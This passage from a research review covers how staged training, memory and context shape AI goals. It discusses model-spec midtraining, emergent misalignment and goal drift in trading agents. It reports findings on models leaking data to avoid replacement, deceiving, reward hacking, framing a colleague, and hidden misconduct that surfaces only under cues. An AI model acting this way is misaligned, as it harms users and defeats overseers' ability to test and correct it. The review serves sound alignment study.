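A small example shows how this produces the effects in the mazes. Suppose $S$ is the identity matrix, so it has no effect, $\tau$ is 0.5, and every feature starts at zero. Each goal must then reach a value of 2. Training on a red diamond adds 1 to red and 1 to diamond. A red cross then already has a value of 1, so training on it in the second stage adds only 0.5 to red and 0.5 to cross.

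| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Diamond keeps its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. Red gets stronger, and cross ends up with half the value it would have had without the first stage. If offered a black diamond and a black cross, the agent that trained on the diamond first would pick the diamond in 62% of the cases where it reached either object. An agent that trained on the cross first would pick the diamond in 38% of such cases.

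In the version of $S$ that Brown and Young fitted to their data, learning about one feature can also lower the value of another. Their fitted parameters let us estimate retention, which the experiment did not report. For an agent that trains on a blue diamond and then a red cross, the formula predicts an 81% chance of reaching a blue diamond placed alone in the maze after the first stage and 76% after the second. When both objects are in the maze, however, the predicted chance of choosing the blue diamond over the red cross falls from 96% to 43%. A retention test would therefore show a small loss but miss the reversed preference that a conflict test would reveal. These are predictions for one pair of goals, and only an experiment could show whether real agents match them.

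The model's general accuracy is some reason to take such predictions seriously. Brown and Young compared the full model with versions that ignored part of the training history, using the KL divergence between predicted and observed choices (lower is better).

| Model | Fitted to all agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
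| Ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Ignoring all but the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Leaving out the first stage makes the model's predictions much worse, but ignoring the order of the stages barely affects them when the model is fitted to all the agents. The order effects are real but account for little of the variation. The study used only one training algorithm, one network design, one random seed per agent and two training stages. Brown and Young also say that much longer training might weaken the influence of old goals.

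### The same fine-tuning, different values

Developers also train language models in stages, first to predict large amounts of text and then, through fine-tuning, on example conversations. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) added a stage in between, known as midtraining. In this stage, the model trains on synthetic documents about its model spec, a statement of how its developers want it to behave and why.

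Li and colleagues' simplest experiment used two copies of the base model Llama 3.1-8B. They trained one copy on documents that attributed a set of cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed the same preferences to a liking for American things. The published *Model Spec Midtraining* dataset includes a mock survey of Llama's food preferences and a review of a Monterey Jack cheese with Llama as the reviewer. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie.

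Those conversations are as ambiguous as CoinRun levels with the coin at the exit, because they fit a preference for cheap things, a preference for American things, or no broader value. After fine-tuning on the same conversations, the two copies had different values. The copy trained on documents about affordability tended to prefer cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the other gave more pro-American answers to questions about economics and culture. These results are averages over four training runs. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly, so the fine-tuning also contributed.

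The effect may not be very reliable at this scale. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models, reconstructing the parts of the data and scoring code that were not available. They asked whether the cheese conversations had more effect on a model that had read the documents. If $T$ is how strongly a model shows the value, with $M$ for the documents and $C$ for the cheese conversations, the quantity is

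$$(T_{M+C}-T_M)-(T_C-T_{none})$$

The interaction between the documents and the conversations would be zero if each had its own separate effect. Across six models and two values, the interaction was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginally positive in one, and indistinguishable from zero in five. The Llama model showed a clear effect for the pro-American documents and none for the affordability ones. Each result came from a single training run.

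Li and colleagues got much larger effects on a safety test. In the test, the model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data. Their spec discussed self-preservation and explained why fear of termination can distort judgement. The fine-tuning data was a set of simple one-question conversations, very different from the test.

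| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining and fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues ran their own tests on the released models and found similar rates for the combination, 3% and 11%. The combination's advantage over fine-tuning alone shrinks as the fine-tuning data grow. On Qwen3-32B, with enough data, fine-tuning with written reasoning did about as well without the documents as with them. Both rates were then near zero, so the test could no longer distinguish the methods.

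### How easily later training overrides the earlier stage

Baines and colleagues also built a language-model version of the coin-and-exit setup. The model acts as a dispatcher who assigns trading voyages to crews in an invented world. It can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter that favours, for example, qualified crews with fewer voyages that year, and never mentions cost. Before fine-tuning, the researchers trained one model on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit.

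Both models were then trained on the same 8,192 examples. In every example, following the charter and seeking profit meant choosing the same crew. In later cases where the two meant choosing different crews, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model had read 190 million tokens of charter documents, but it now followed the charter 13% of the time, down from 90%. The profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels was also enough to change the agent's behaviour. An earlier goal can apparently survive a lot of neutral later training but still give way to a small amount that contradicts it.

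In conversation, the fine-tuned charter models knew the charter about equally well with or without the 2% of profit examples, and were about equally likely to say they preferred following rules to making a profit. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a similar gap in Gemini 3 Flash, whose early versions could list the traits in their midtraining documents before they reliably showed those traits in conversation. Later versions improved on most of the team's alignment tests.

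Midtraining sometimes still helped when the fine-tuning data included opposing examples. When Baines and colleagues put 2% opposing examples into the fine-tuning data for the email-agent test, the rate of harmful actions by the midtrained Qwen2.5-32B rose from 6% to 31%. Without midtraining, the rate with the same opposing examples was 65%.

The effect of earlier training also depends on the kind of training that follows. In another dispatch experiment, reading the charter documents increased a Gemma model's charter choices by 34% when the next stage was supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but by only 8% when it was reinforcement learning on ambiguous cases without written reasoning. After that reinforcement learning, the model usually chose the cheapest crew, even though the profit and charter motives had earned equal reward. With written reasoning, the model often discussed the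 charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, but still chose the cheapest crew.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) raises more doubt about whether such effects last. The researchers used a model about the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. They trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of stories, articles and other texts in which AI systems behave well, and a second on a similar amount of text in which AI systems behave badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through the same reasoning training, which combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other questions.

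On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were small. On most conversation tests, the model that had read about good behaviour and the one that had read about bad behaviour scored about the same. On one, the model that had read about misbehaving AI systems did better, contrary to expectation. On tests in which the models acted as agents, the three averages were not significantly different. OpenAI concluded that the effects tended to disappear after reasoning training.

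This result does not directly contradict the cheese experiment. OpenAI's documents were mostly about fictional AI systems and did not explain the model's own spec. Its pipeline also left out safety training, so the model was not then trained on examples of good conduct that the documents could have helped it interpret. In Li and colleagues' email-agent test, the documents alone had much less effect than the documents combined with such examples. However, OpenAI's training sequence was closer to a commercial model's. Baines and colleagues also cite work at Anthropic in which the effects of documents about a model's constitution persisted through reinforcement learning, so the evidence is mixed.

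### Models that match now and diverge later

Earlier training may leave an influence that no current test detects. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained language model with a billion weights. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from one kind of source, such as general web pages, mathematics, or safety text containing harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. They then fine-tuned all six on the same data, which included examples of refusing harmful requests.

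After fine-tuning, the safety copy and the web copy scored within about one point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability. The researchers then gave both the same further training on pairs of better and worse answers to make them more helpful. The web copy's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32.2 percentage points, and the safety copy's by 24.0. When the researchers instead used reinforcement learning to teach both copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the copies learnt the task equally well, but the web copy's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety copy's by 6.1.

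The same update changed the two copies by different amounts, even though a developer comparing them after fine-tuning would have had no reason to prefer one. Lu and colleagues measured refusals and did not test for goals. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests, so it had kept a broad tendency to refuse rather than a finer ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

The timing of the safety text also mattered. In a separate comparison, models read safety text and general web text in either order before fine-tuning. Those that read the safety text last lost about 21 points of refusal on average across three benchmarks, while those that read it first lost about 36. In the mazes, however, features from the first stage kept much of their value and, when the goals overlapped, limited what was learnt in the second. Neither earlier nor later training always has more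 influence. The size of a stage relative to previous training also matters. The safety text reduced the loss of refusals by about 9 points when it amounted to 1% of the model's previous training, but by only about half a point when the same amount of text came after 4 trillion tokens.

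## Language models that keep their skills while their conduct changes

Lu and colleagues' models lost some of their refusals while learning to find greatest common divisors. Narrow training can also change a language model's conduct in areas unrelated to the task. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the models began to behave badly in ordinary conversation. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

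### One fault in training, many kinds of misconduct

Researchers trained GPT-4o on coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) explains that the user had not asked for insecure code and the assistant gave no warning about it. After this training, about 20% of GPT-4o's answers to a set of general questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", were misaligned. These answers included praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice. The rate rose to 65% when the researchers changed the prompts to resemble coding tasks.

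Betley and colleagues also trained two kinds of control model. One learnt from secure code written for the same requests. The other learnt from the same insecure code, but the user requested it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither showed broad misalignment on the general questions. Writing insecure code that the user didn't request is consistent with both a narrow habit of writing bad code and a general willingness to harm the user. The general questions work as a conflict test because only a general willingness to harm would produce bad answers to them.

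A later replication in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found a weaker effect, which the educational framing did not prevent. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 2% to 5% of the time, compared with 0% for the untouched model, and their answers were just as coherent. Two models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers 6% and 7% of the time, though their answers were less coherent. The uncertainty ranges are too wide to say which data did more harm.

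There are at least four explanations for such a change, and they predict different things:

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Changed goal | The model competently pursues a different end wherever the old and new ends conflict, including when it acts with tools |
| Changed persona | Several unrelated kinds of misconduct appear together, as if the model were playing another character, and cues in the prompt can bring that character out |
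| Weaker refusals | The model complies with more harmful requests but still answers harmless questions properly |
| Lost competence | Answers become confused or wrong, and scores on unrelated skills fall |

A lasting change of persona also changes the behavioural objective, since the model now acts differently across many situations. But there may be no single goal that predicts what the new persona will do. Weaker refusals explain little of Betley and colleagues' result, because the general questions were harmless and the model had no reason to refuse them. Lost competence is harder to rule out as an explanation.

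### Checking for lost competence

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many studies of emergent misalignment have not ruled out the possibility that fine-tuning damages a model's reasoning or its earlier safety training without giving it a new character. Many studies also use only about 50 questions, and some use fewer than ten. When the researchers rescored one set of answers with different judge models and thresholds, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

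They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B on odd but harmless data. Its coherent answers were misaligned 5.9% of the time after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.5% of the time after training on scatological themes. A rate of around 5% may therefore be weak evidence of what is wrong with the training data. The rates in the replication above fall in this range, although the two studies' methods differ too much for a close comparison.

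Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues built the EMERGE benchmark to separate these possibilities (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misconduct with 3,202 test items, leaving out items from the same domain as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misconduct, so neither the prompts nor fine-tuning itself explains the effect.

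If $r_b(M)$ is how often the original model $M$ shows behaviour $b$, and $M'$ is the model after fine-tuning, the benchmark reports

$$\Delta_b=\frac{r_b(M')-r_b(M)}{1-r_b(M)}$$

A model whose deception rate rose from 50% to 75% would score 0.5, because it had moved halfway to the worst possible rate. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets for six of the models. Capability is the average change on tests of science knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following.

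| Model | Average misconduct, $\Delta$ | Deception, $\Delta$ | Capability, points | Coherent answers, points | Refusals, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 | −23.0 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 | −11.1 | −4.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 | −14.2 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 | −12.9 | −1.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 | −0.9 | +0.9 |
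| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

Ministral's result is ambiguous, because the model with the most misconduct also lost a good deal of skill and coherence. Gemma-4-31B is a much clearer case, because its capability, coherence and refusals hardly changed while it deceived more often. The models already gave deceptive answers in 46% to 70% of cases before fine-tuning, so Gemma's score corresponds to a rise of roughly 13 to 23 percentage points.

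The model may have acquired a goal that deception serves, or just a habit of deceiving, and the benchmark results are consistent with both. Lost competence and weaker refusals don't explain that rise in deception well. A complete change of persona doesn't fit either, since the other seven kinds of misconduct increased only slightly.

Qwen3.8-27B barely changed. Domingues and colleagues suggest that its unusual architecture may have limited the adapters' effect, because the adapters reached the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. The team trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so another run might give somewhat different results.

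Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked more directly at forgetting. Fine-tuning might partly erase a model's safety training and expose habits it picked up in pretraining. In most of their runs, misalignment increased as the model fitted the narrow data better. None of the several learning-rate schedules they tried produced a model that had learnt the data equally well and was much less misaligned.

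On two large sets of questions, the fine-tuned models' scores had an average correlation of 0.3 with those of the pretrained model, which had never received safety training. This gives some support to the forgetting explanation. But different narrow datasets did not produce nearly the same score on each question, as they should have if the starting model alone determined the outcome.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models on human answers to chemistry questions. Training on the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, and training on the most downvoted answers caused more. Some of the damage therefore seems to come from narrow training in general, and some from the content of the answers.

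### Adapters trained in three phases

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether misalignment is as easy to remove as it is to create, using a design close to continual learning. The researchers froze the weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and trained an adapter on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Other runs started and ended with safe advice. The data consisted of 6,000 financial questions, each with a safe and a risky answer. At intervals during training, the researchers asked the model eight harmless general questions, 50 times each.

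The first round of training on risky advice made the model misaligned. Just 40 examples of safe advice then appeared to realign it, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. This looked like strong evidence that brief training on safe advice could have a lasting effect.

However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues gave both kinds of answer similar lengths, the risky advice still had its effect, but the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign a realigned model again. Anyone comparing stages of training needs to rule out superficial differences such as answer length before concluding that an earlier stage protected the model.

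Rao and colleagues also tested the model on StrongREJECT, which measures whether models comply with harmful requests, and found no strong sign of misalignment. The model gave harmful answers to harmless questions, while its responses to harmful requests stayed much the same. A developer who tested only refusals could have missed the change. The researchers counted only coherent answers as misaligned, but they did not measure other skills, so some loss of competence is possible.

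A change of persona would explain why different faults in the training data lead to similar misconduct. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three adapters on a frozen Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. On questions outside the training domains, the misalignment rates were 27%, 35% and 27%, respectively.

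They then looked for the individual attention components, called heads, that contributed most to the misaligned behaviour. Three heads were among the top five in all three models. Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model changed the misalignment rates on nine test prompts as follows:

| Training data | Nothing replaced | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
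|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports recommendations | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The replacement removed misconduct, and the models still gave at least as many coherent answers as before. General damage would probably not be concentrated in the same few heads across three separately trained models. The result is consistent with each kind of bad advice strengthening a common disposition, but the test used only nine prompts, and the shared component could partly concern style.

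### When nothing in the training data is wrong

Most developers who adapt a model train it on correct answers. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* whether this also changes the model's conduct. They trained four models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights on either mathematics or programming, and measured 15 aspects of alignment before and after.

They compared supervised fine-tuning on written solutions with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's own solutions. Each method produced 60 results, one for each combination of model and aspect, averaged over the two subjects. They then used a statistical test to classify each result as shifted, equivalent to the original within five percentage points, or unclear.

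| Training | Average size of shift | Shifted | Equivalent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.96 points | 18 of 60 | 32 of 60 | 10 of 60 |
| RLVR | 1.53 points | 3 of 60 | 47 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

Elcock and colleagues report that RLVR improved task accuracy, but they do not give task scores beside the shifts, so it is unclear whether supervised fine-tuning would still have caused more drift if both methods had taught the models equally well. Both methods used the same amount of data, but supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate four times as high as RLVR's on mathematics and twice as high on programming. RLVR also included a small penalty for moving away from the original model. These settings could explain some of the difference in drift.

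Supervised fine-tuning affected safety, factuality and "controllability" most. Controllability covered six aspects, including whether a model says it would accept correction, seek power or avoid being shut down. Individual changes ranged from a loss of 26 points to a gain of 18, with about as many improvements as declines, so their average could have been close to zero even though the model's conduct changed a great deal.

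Different explanations suit different parts of this result. When a model refuses fewer harmful requests, its refusals have weakened by definition. One model trained on mathematics had lost 7.4 points on instruction following by the first checkpoint and 11.8 by the last, which looks more like lost competence. Changes in models' answers about power or shutdown are closer to evidence about goals. However, those tests asked the model to choose between two written answers, and Baines and colleagues' dispatchers could state a preference for following rules while acting for profit.

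All three clear shifts under RLVR occurred in Llama 3.1-8B. It became better at resisting attempts to trick it into harmful answers and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but it also made up more facts. RLVR therefore still changed alignment, though less.

The researchers also ran supervised fine-tuning with a KL penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the original model. For two of the models, they tracked 112 more detailed measures:

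| Strength of penalty, $\beta$ | Average size of shift | Measures that shifted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 points | 32 of 112 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 points | 33 of 112 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 points | 27 of 112 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 points | 13 of 112 |

The penalty covered only the mathematics and programming prompts, but it also reduced drift on questions about safety and honesty. That is more encouraging than the coin-and-exit example, where a small divergence on new levels did not determine how the learner responded to the coin. However, a strong penalty may have limited what the models learnt, and we can't tell without the missing task scores. The penalty also reduced helpful changes as well as harmful ones.

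### Repairs that fail in another setting

A developer who finds misconduct might train the model on good examples until it passes the tests. Dubiński and colleagues did this with GPT-4o models that had been trained on insecure code. After training on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. One of them also showed no meaningful drop on TruthfulQA, where Betley and colleagues' misaligned models had dropped to 47.4%. However, the models still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when the researchers asked for answers formatted as Python code, about ten times the rate without that request.

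Mixing good and bad examples in one dataset hid much more misalignment. When a GPT-4o model was trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation, under 0.4% of its answers to the usual questions were misaligned, but the share rose to 25% with the Python format.

In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The resulting GPT-4o model never gave a misaligned answer to the usual questions, and it matched the original on TruthfulQA. But it gave a misaligned answer 8.7% of the time when a question about being bored mentioned a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

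The misconduct came and went with the word "fishing", so a general loss of competence would not explain it. Dubiński and colleagues interpret the results as context-dependent personas. The misconduct that followed a cue included harmful advice, extreme views and deception, so the models had learnt more than to put poison in fish recipes.

Researchers found these shifts because they tested for them, and a developer would have to suspect a particular change, or test very widely, to notice it. Betley and colleagues had treated the models trained on educational insecure code as clean controls. When Dubiński and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 models trained on that data the same questions, but presented the questions as material for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. In Domingues and colleagues' benchmark, models trained on insecure code scored zero on the original eight questions but showed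 a shift of 0.18 in discrimination.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar gap in 2025, in a more realistic setting. They used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks that allowed reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing the task as intended. The models learnt to cheat and became misaligned more broadly. The researchers then gave them safety training on prompts resembling ordinary chat. Dubiński and colleagues report that misalignment fell to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some agentic tests, where the model carries out tasks instead of just answering questions.

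The repair therefore changed how the models talked more than how they acted. The agentic tests resemble the coding tasks in which the models had learnt to cheat, so the difference could come from another persona that depends on context. It could also come from a goal that the models pursued only when they had the means to act.

Attempts to reproduce the broader effect have had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom, working at the UK AI Security Institute, used openly available models. Their models regularly learnt to cheat, but only some became clearly misaligned. One version of OLMo-7B gave misaligned answers to 2.5% of Betley and colleagues' questions. In an agentic test, the same model worked as a trading assistant and learnt that the firm would expand its AI trading programme if one more human manager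 broke the rules. It framed a colleague in 65% of trials. A control model trained on the same tasks without the loopholes also drifted slightly towards misconduct, so cheating may not account for all of the misconduct.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on varied coding tasks that the models could cheat on, and found essentially no broad misalignment in either chat or agentic tests. Both models learnt to cheat, and they also cheated more often than before on unfamiliar tasks, especially ones that resembled the training. In new settings, however, they often tried one trick and gave up.

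Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learnt a collection of tricks and a mild tendency to use them, rather than a strong drive for reward. Both models did become broadly misaligned after ordinary fine-tuning on bad examples. The outcome may have differed because MacDiarmid and colleagues, and Golechha and colleagues in some of their runs, had first trained their models on documents about reward hacking. Those documents may have taught the models to associate cheating with a bad character.

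In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether documents could instead break that link. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, which the model could pass by cheating. Misalignment rose as the model learnt to cheat, but not in runs where it never learnt to. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented the wider misconduct.

They then gave other copies about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. These copies spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debates and approved of their own cheating. Yet after the same reinforcement learning they were more misaligned than the copies that had not read the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The change in what the models said about cheating did not predict how they would behave after learning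 to cheat.

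## Agents that learn from their own context and memory

In nearly all the experiments so far, a model's conduct changed because someone trained it. A deployed agent can also change through what it reads and records while it works. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish three levels at which a deployed system can learn:

| Where the system learns | Example | How long the change lasts | Weights |
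|---|---|---|---|
| Context, the text it can take into account at one time | A user's correction earlier in a conversation | Until the session ends | Fixed |
| Stored memory | Notes that an agent writes and reads back later | Across sessions | Fixed |
| Parameters | Training on experience after release | Across sessions | Change |

Penalties, replay and frozen subnetworks all work at the third level. At the first two, every weight stays as it was, yet the system's behaviour can still change. If $z_{s,t}$ is the system's state after turn $t$ of session $s$, including its weights, the conversation and any stored notes, its answer to a request $x$ comes from the distribution

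$$p(\cdot\mid z_{s,t},\,x)$$

The same request can therefore get a different answer next week from identical weights.

An agent with fixed weights can still behave differently on a new task, because it carries its history into that task as part of its input. The weights compute the same function of the input as before, but users rely on the whole system. In the coin-and-exit example, an adapter added 1.8 to a frozen learner's score and made it go to the exit. A stored note with the same effect would also make it go to the exit, and checking the weights would not reveal the change. Deleting the note would restore the old choice, just as removing the adapter did.

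### Memories of what worked

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent work through software problems for three rounds and keep summaries of the strategies that helped. When they then asked it for harmful code, it refused 99.4% of the requests with an empty memory but only 54.4% with the summaries in its context. The success rate of the harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The comparison doesn't show whether the strategies themselves mattered or whether any long stretch of coding notes would have done the same, and fewer refusals don't necessarily mean that the agent had a new goal.

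In another experiment, closer to the problem of proxies, the researchers wrote 40 histories of past actions and feedback in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven models as memories. In more than 60% of cases, leading models took the kind of action that had the best record, even though it harmed the user or the business. When a user had been shot, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. The histories are ambiguous in the same way as CoinRun's training levels, because they fit both the goal of helping people and the goal of getting good feedback. Since the researchers wrote the histories by hand, the results show that a misleading history can lead models to act harmfully, but not how often agents would build up such a history themselves.

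An accurate memory can affect decisions to which it is irrelevant. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories of a user's traits, such as impatience or care with money, and set them tasks where those traits were irrelevant. The traits affected the settings that all eight models chose when using software tools. Their choices got worse in 38% to 83% of cases, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral. The researchers refined their 105 scenarios to provoke this failure, so it is probably rarer in ordinary use.

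Memory can also help an agent keep to its overall objective. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, notes that agents often choose actions that make sense locally but lead away from that objective, and that a persistent, explicit statement of the goal reduces this drift.

### Goal drift in a trading simulation

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents keep a goal over a long task. Each agent managed the portfolio of a fictional investment firm. Its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, gave it a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step represented a quarter of a year, in which the agent received new prices and bought or sold shares.

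In the hardest version, the agent first had to maximise profit as a means to its assigned goal. It then had to notice for itself when the firm's assets passed a threshold, such as $5 billion, and return to cutting emissions. The system prompt told it to sell its high-emission shares at that point. The researchers varied the length of the profit phase and then watched the agent for ten more steps. In some runs, emails and news stories during those steps urged it to keep pursuing profit.

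They scored two kinds of drift, each relative to a baseline run in which the agent pursued its assigned goal from the start without any pressure:

$$D_{\rm action}=\max(0,\ \phi_b-\phi_e),\qquad D_{\rm inaction}=\max(0,\ \psi_e-\psi_b)$$

Here $\phi$ is the share of available money that the agent put into shares suited to its assigned goal, and $\psi$ is the share of its final portfolio still in shares suited to its temporary goal. The subscripts $b$ and $e$ mark the baseline and the evaluated run. If an agent put 90% of its money into low-emission shares in the baseline but only 65% after the switch, its action score would be 0.25. If high-emission shares made up 5% of its final portfolio in the baseline and 45% in the evaluated run, its inaction score would be 0.40.

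All four models drifted more after longer profit phases, but by very different amounts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an action score of zero in all 240 runs that involved a switch. It showed slight inaction only in the most difficult conditions, even after a profit phase of 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 steps. Without outside pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost only the right shares after the switch but increasingly failed to sell the old ones. Failing to sell is weaker evidence of a changed goal, because the model's new purchases still served the assigned one.

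In runs with outside pressure but no switch, agents drifted both from profit towards emissions and from emissions towards profit, so a preference for one goal doesn't explain all of the drift. A system prompt that told the agent to pursue its "one and only goal" nearly eliminated this drift, but it didn't prevent drift after a switch, when the agent had to stop doing what it had been doing for many steps.

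To find out why, the researchers replaced the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token. Most drift scores were much lower, so distance from the original instruction explains little of the drift. They then restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings. Drift grew as these replies accumulated, which suggests that agents partly copy the pattern of their earlier responses. Models that had drifted more in the original test tended to drift more here too, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant.

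The models' stated goals roughly matched their actions. At the end of the runs with both a switch and outside pressure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated a goal that conflicted with its assigned one, while GPT-4o mini usually did.

### Drift inherited from another agent

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulation with newer models, most of them from 2025. With profit as the assigned goal, these models barely drifted over 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then gave the models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had them continue it for ten steps.

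Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to carry it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a harder test, where the inherited history included a 32-step temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten steps.

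Some of this drift may come from models misunderstanding the task. In the harder test, many models invested new money correctly but kept the shares they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt explicitly required agents to use the whole budget, including money already invested. When the researchers left that requirement out of the first test's prompt, GPT-5-mini no longer adhered perfectly to its goal.

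An agent's own history can have a similar effect. The researchers let models pursue profit for 15 steps, then edited the original system prompt to ask for lower emissions, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. Claude with reasoning usually switched to lowering emissions, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably did.

A tendency to obey the system prompt did not predict resistance to drift. When a user openly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two GPT-5 models, yet it readily inherited drift. Drift also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the assigned goal was to put insured patients first, most models recovered fully from GPT-4o mini's history. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is less likely to cause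 confusion than managing a portfolio.

Context can also bring out values that a model already has. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks and an instruction that favoured one value over another, while comments in the code supported the other value. One instruction told GPT-5 mini to save time by not rechecking users' login tokens. By the ninth task, it broke this instruction in every run, but it rarely broke instructions that favoured security. Grok Code Fast 1 departed from the general pattern by drifting away from protecting privacy.

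Such drift may not grow indefinitely. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that models' drift from the user's original instructions levelled off in long conversations, and that simple reminders of the goal reduced it.

### When constant learning corrects a wrong goal

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on agents that learn after release, lists faster correction as a possible benefit. If an agent misbehaves in a new situation, its developers could retrain it at once. This might suggest that a system that keeps learning needs no special protection for its goals, because further training corrects the mistakes a wrong goal causes.

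Tree Gridworld, where Shah and colleagues' agent felled all the trees in most of its environments before it learnt to leave some standing, shows how this can go wrong. The grid starts with ten trees, each one the agent chops earns 1 point, and nobody resets the environment. When $n$ trees are standing, the chance that a new one appears at the next step is

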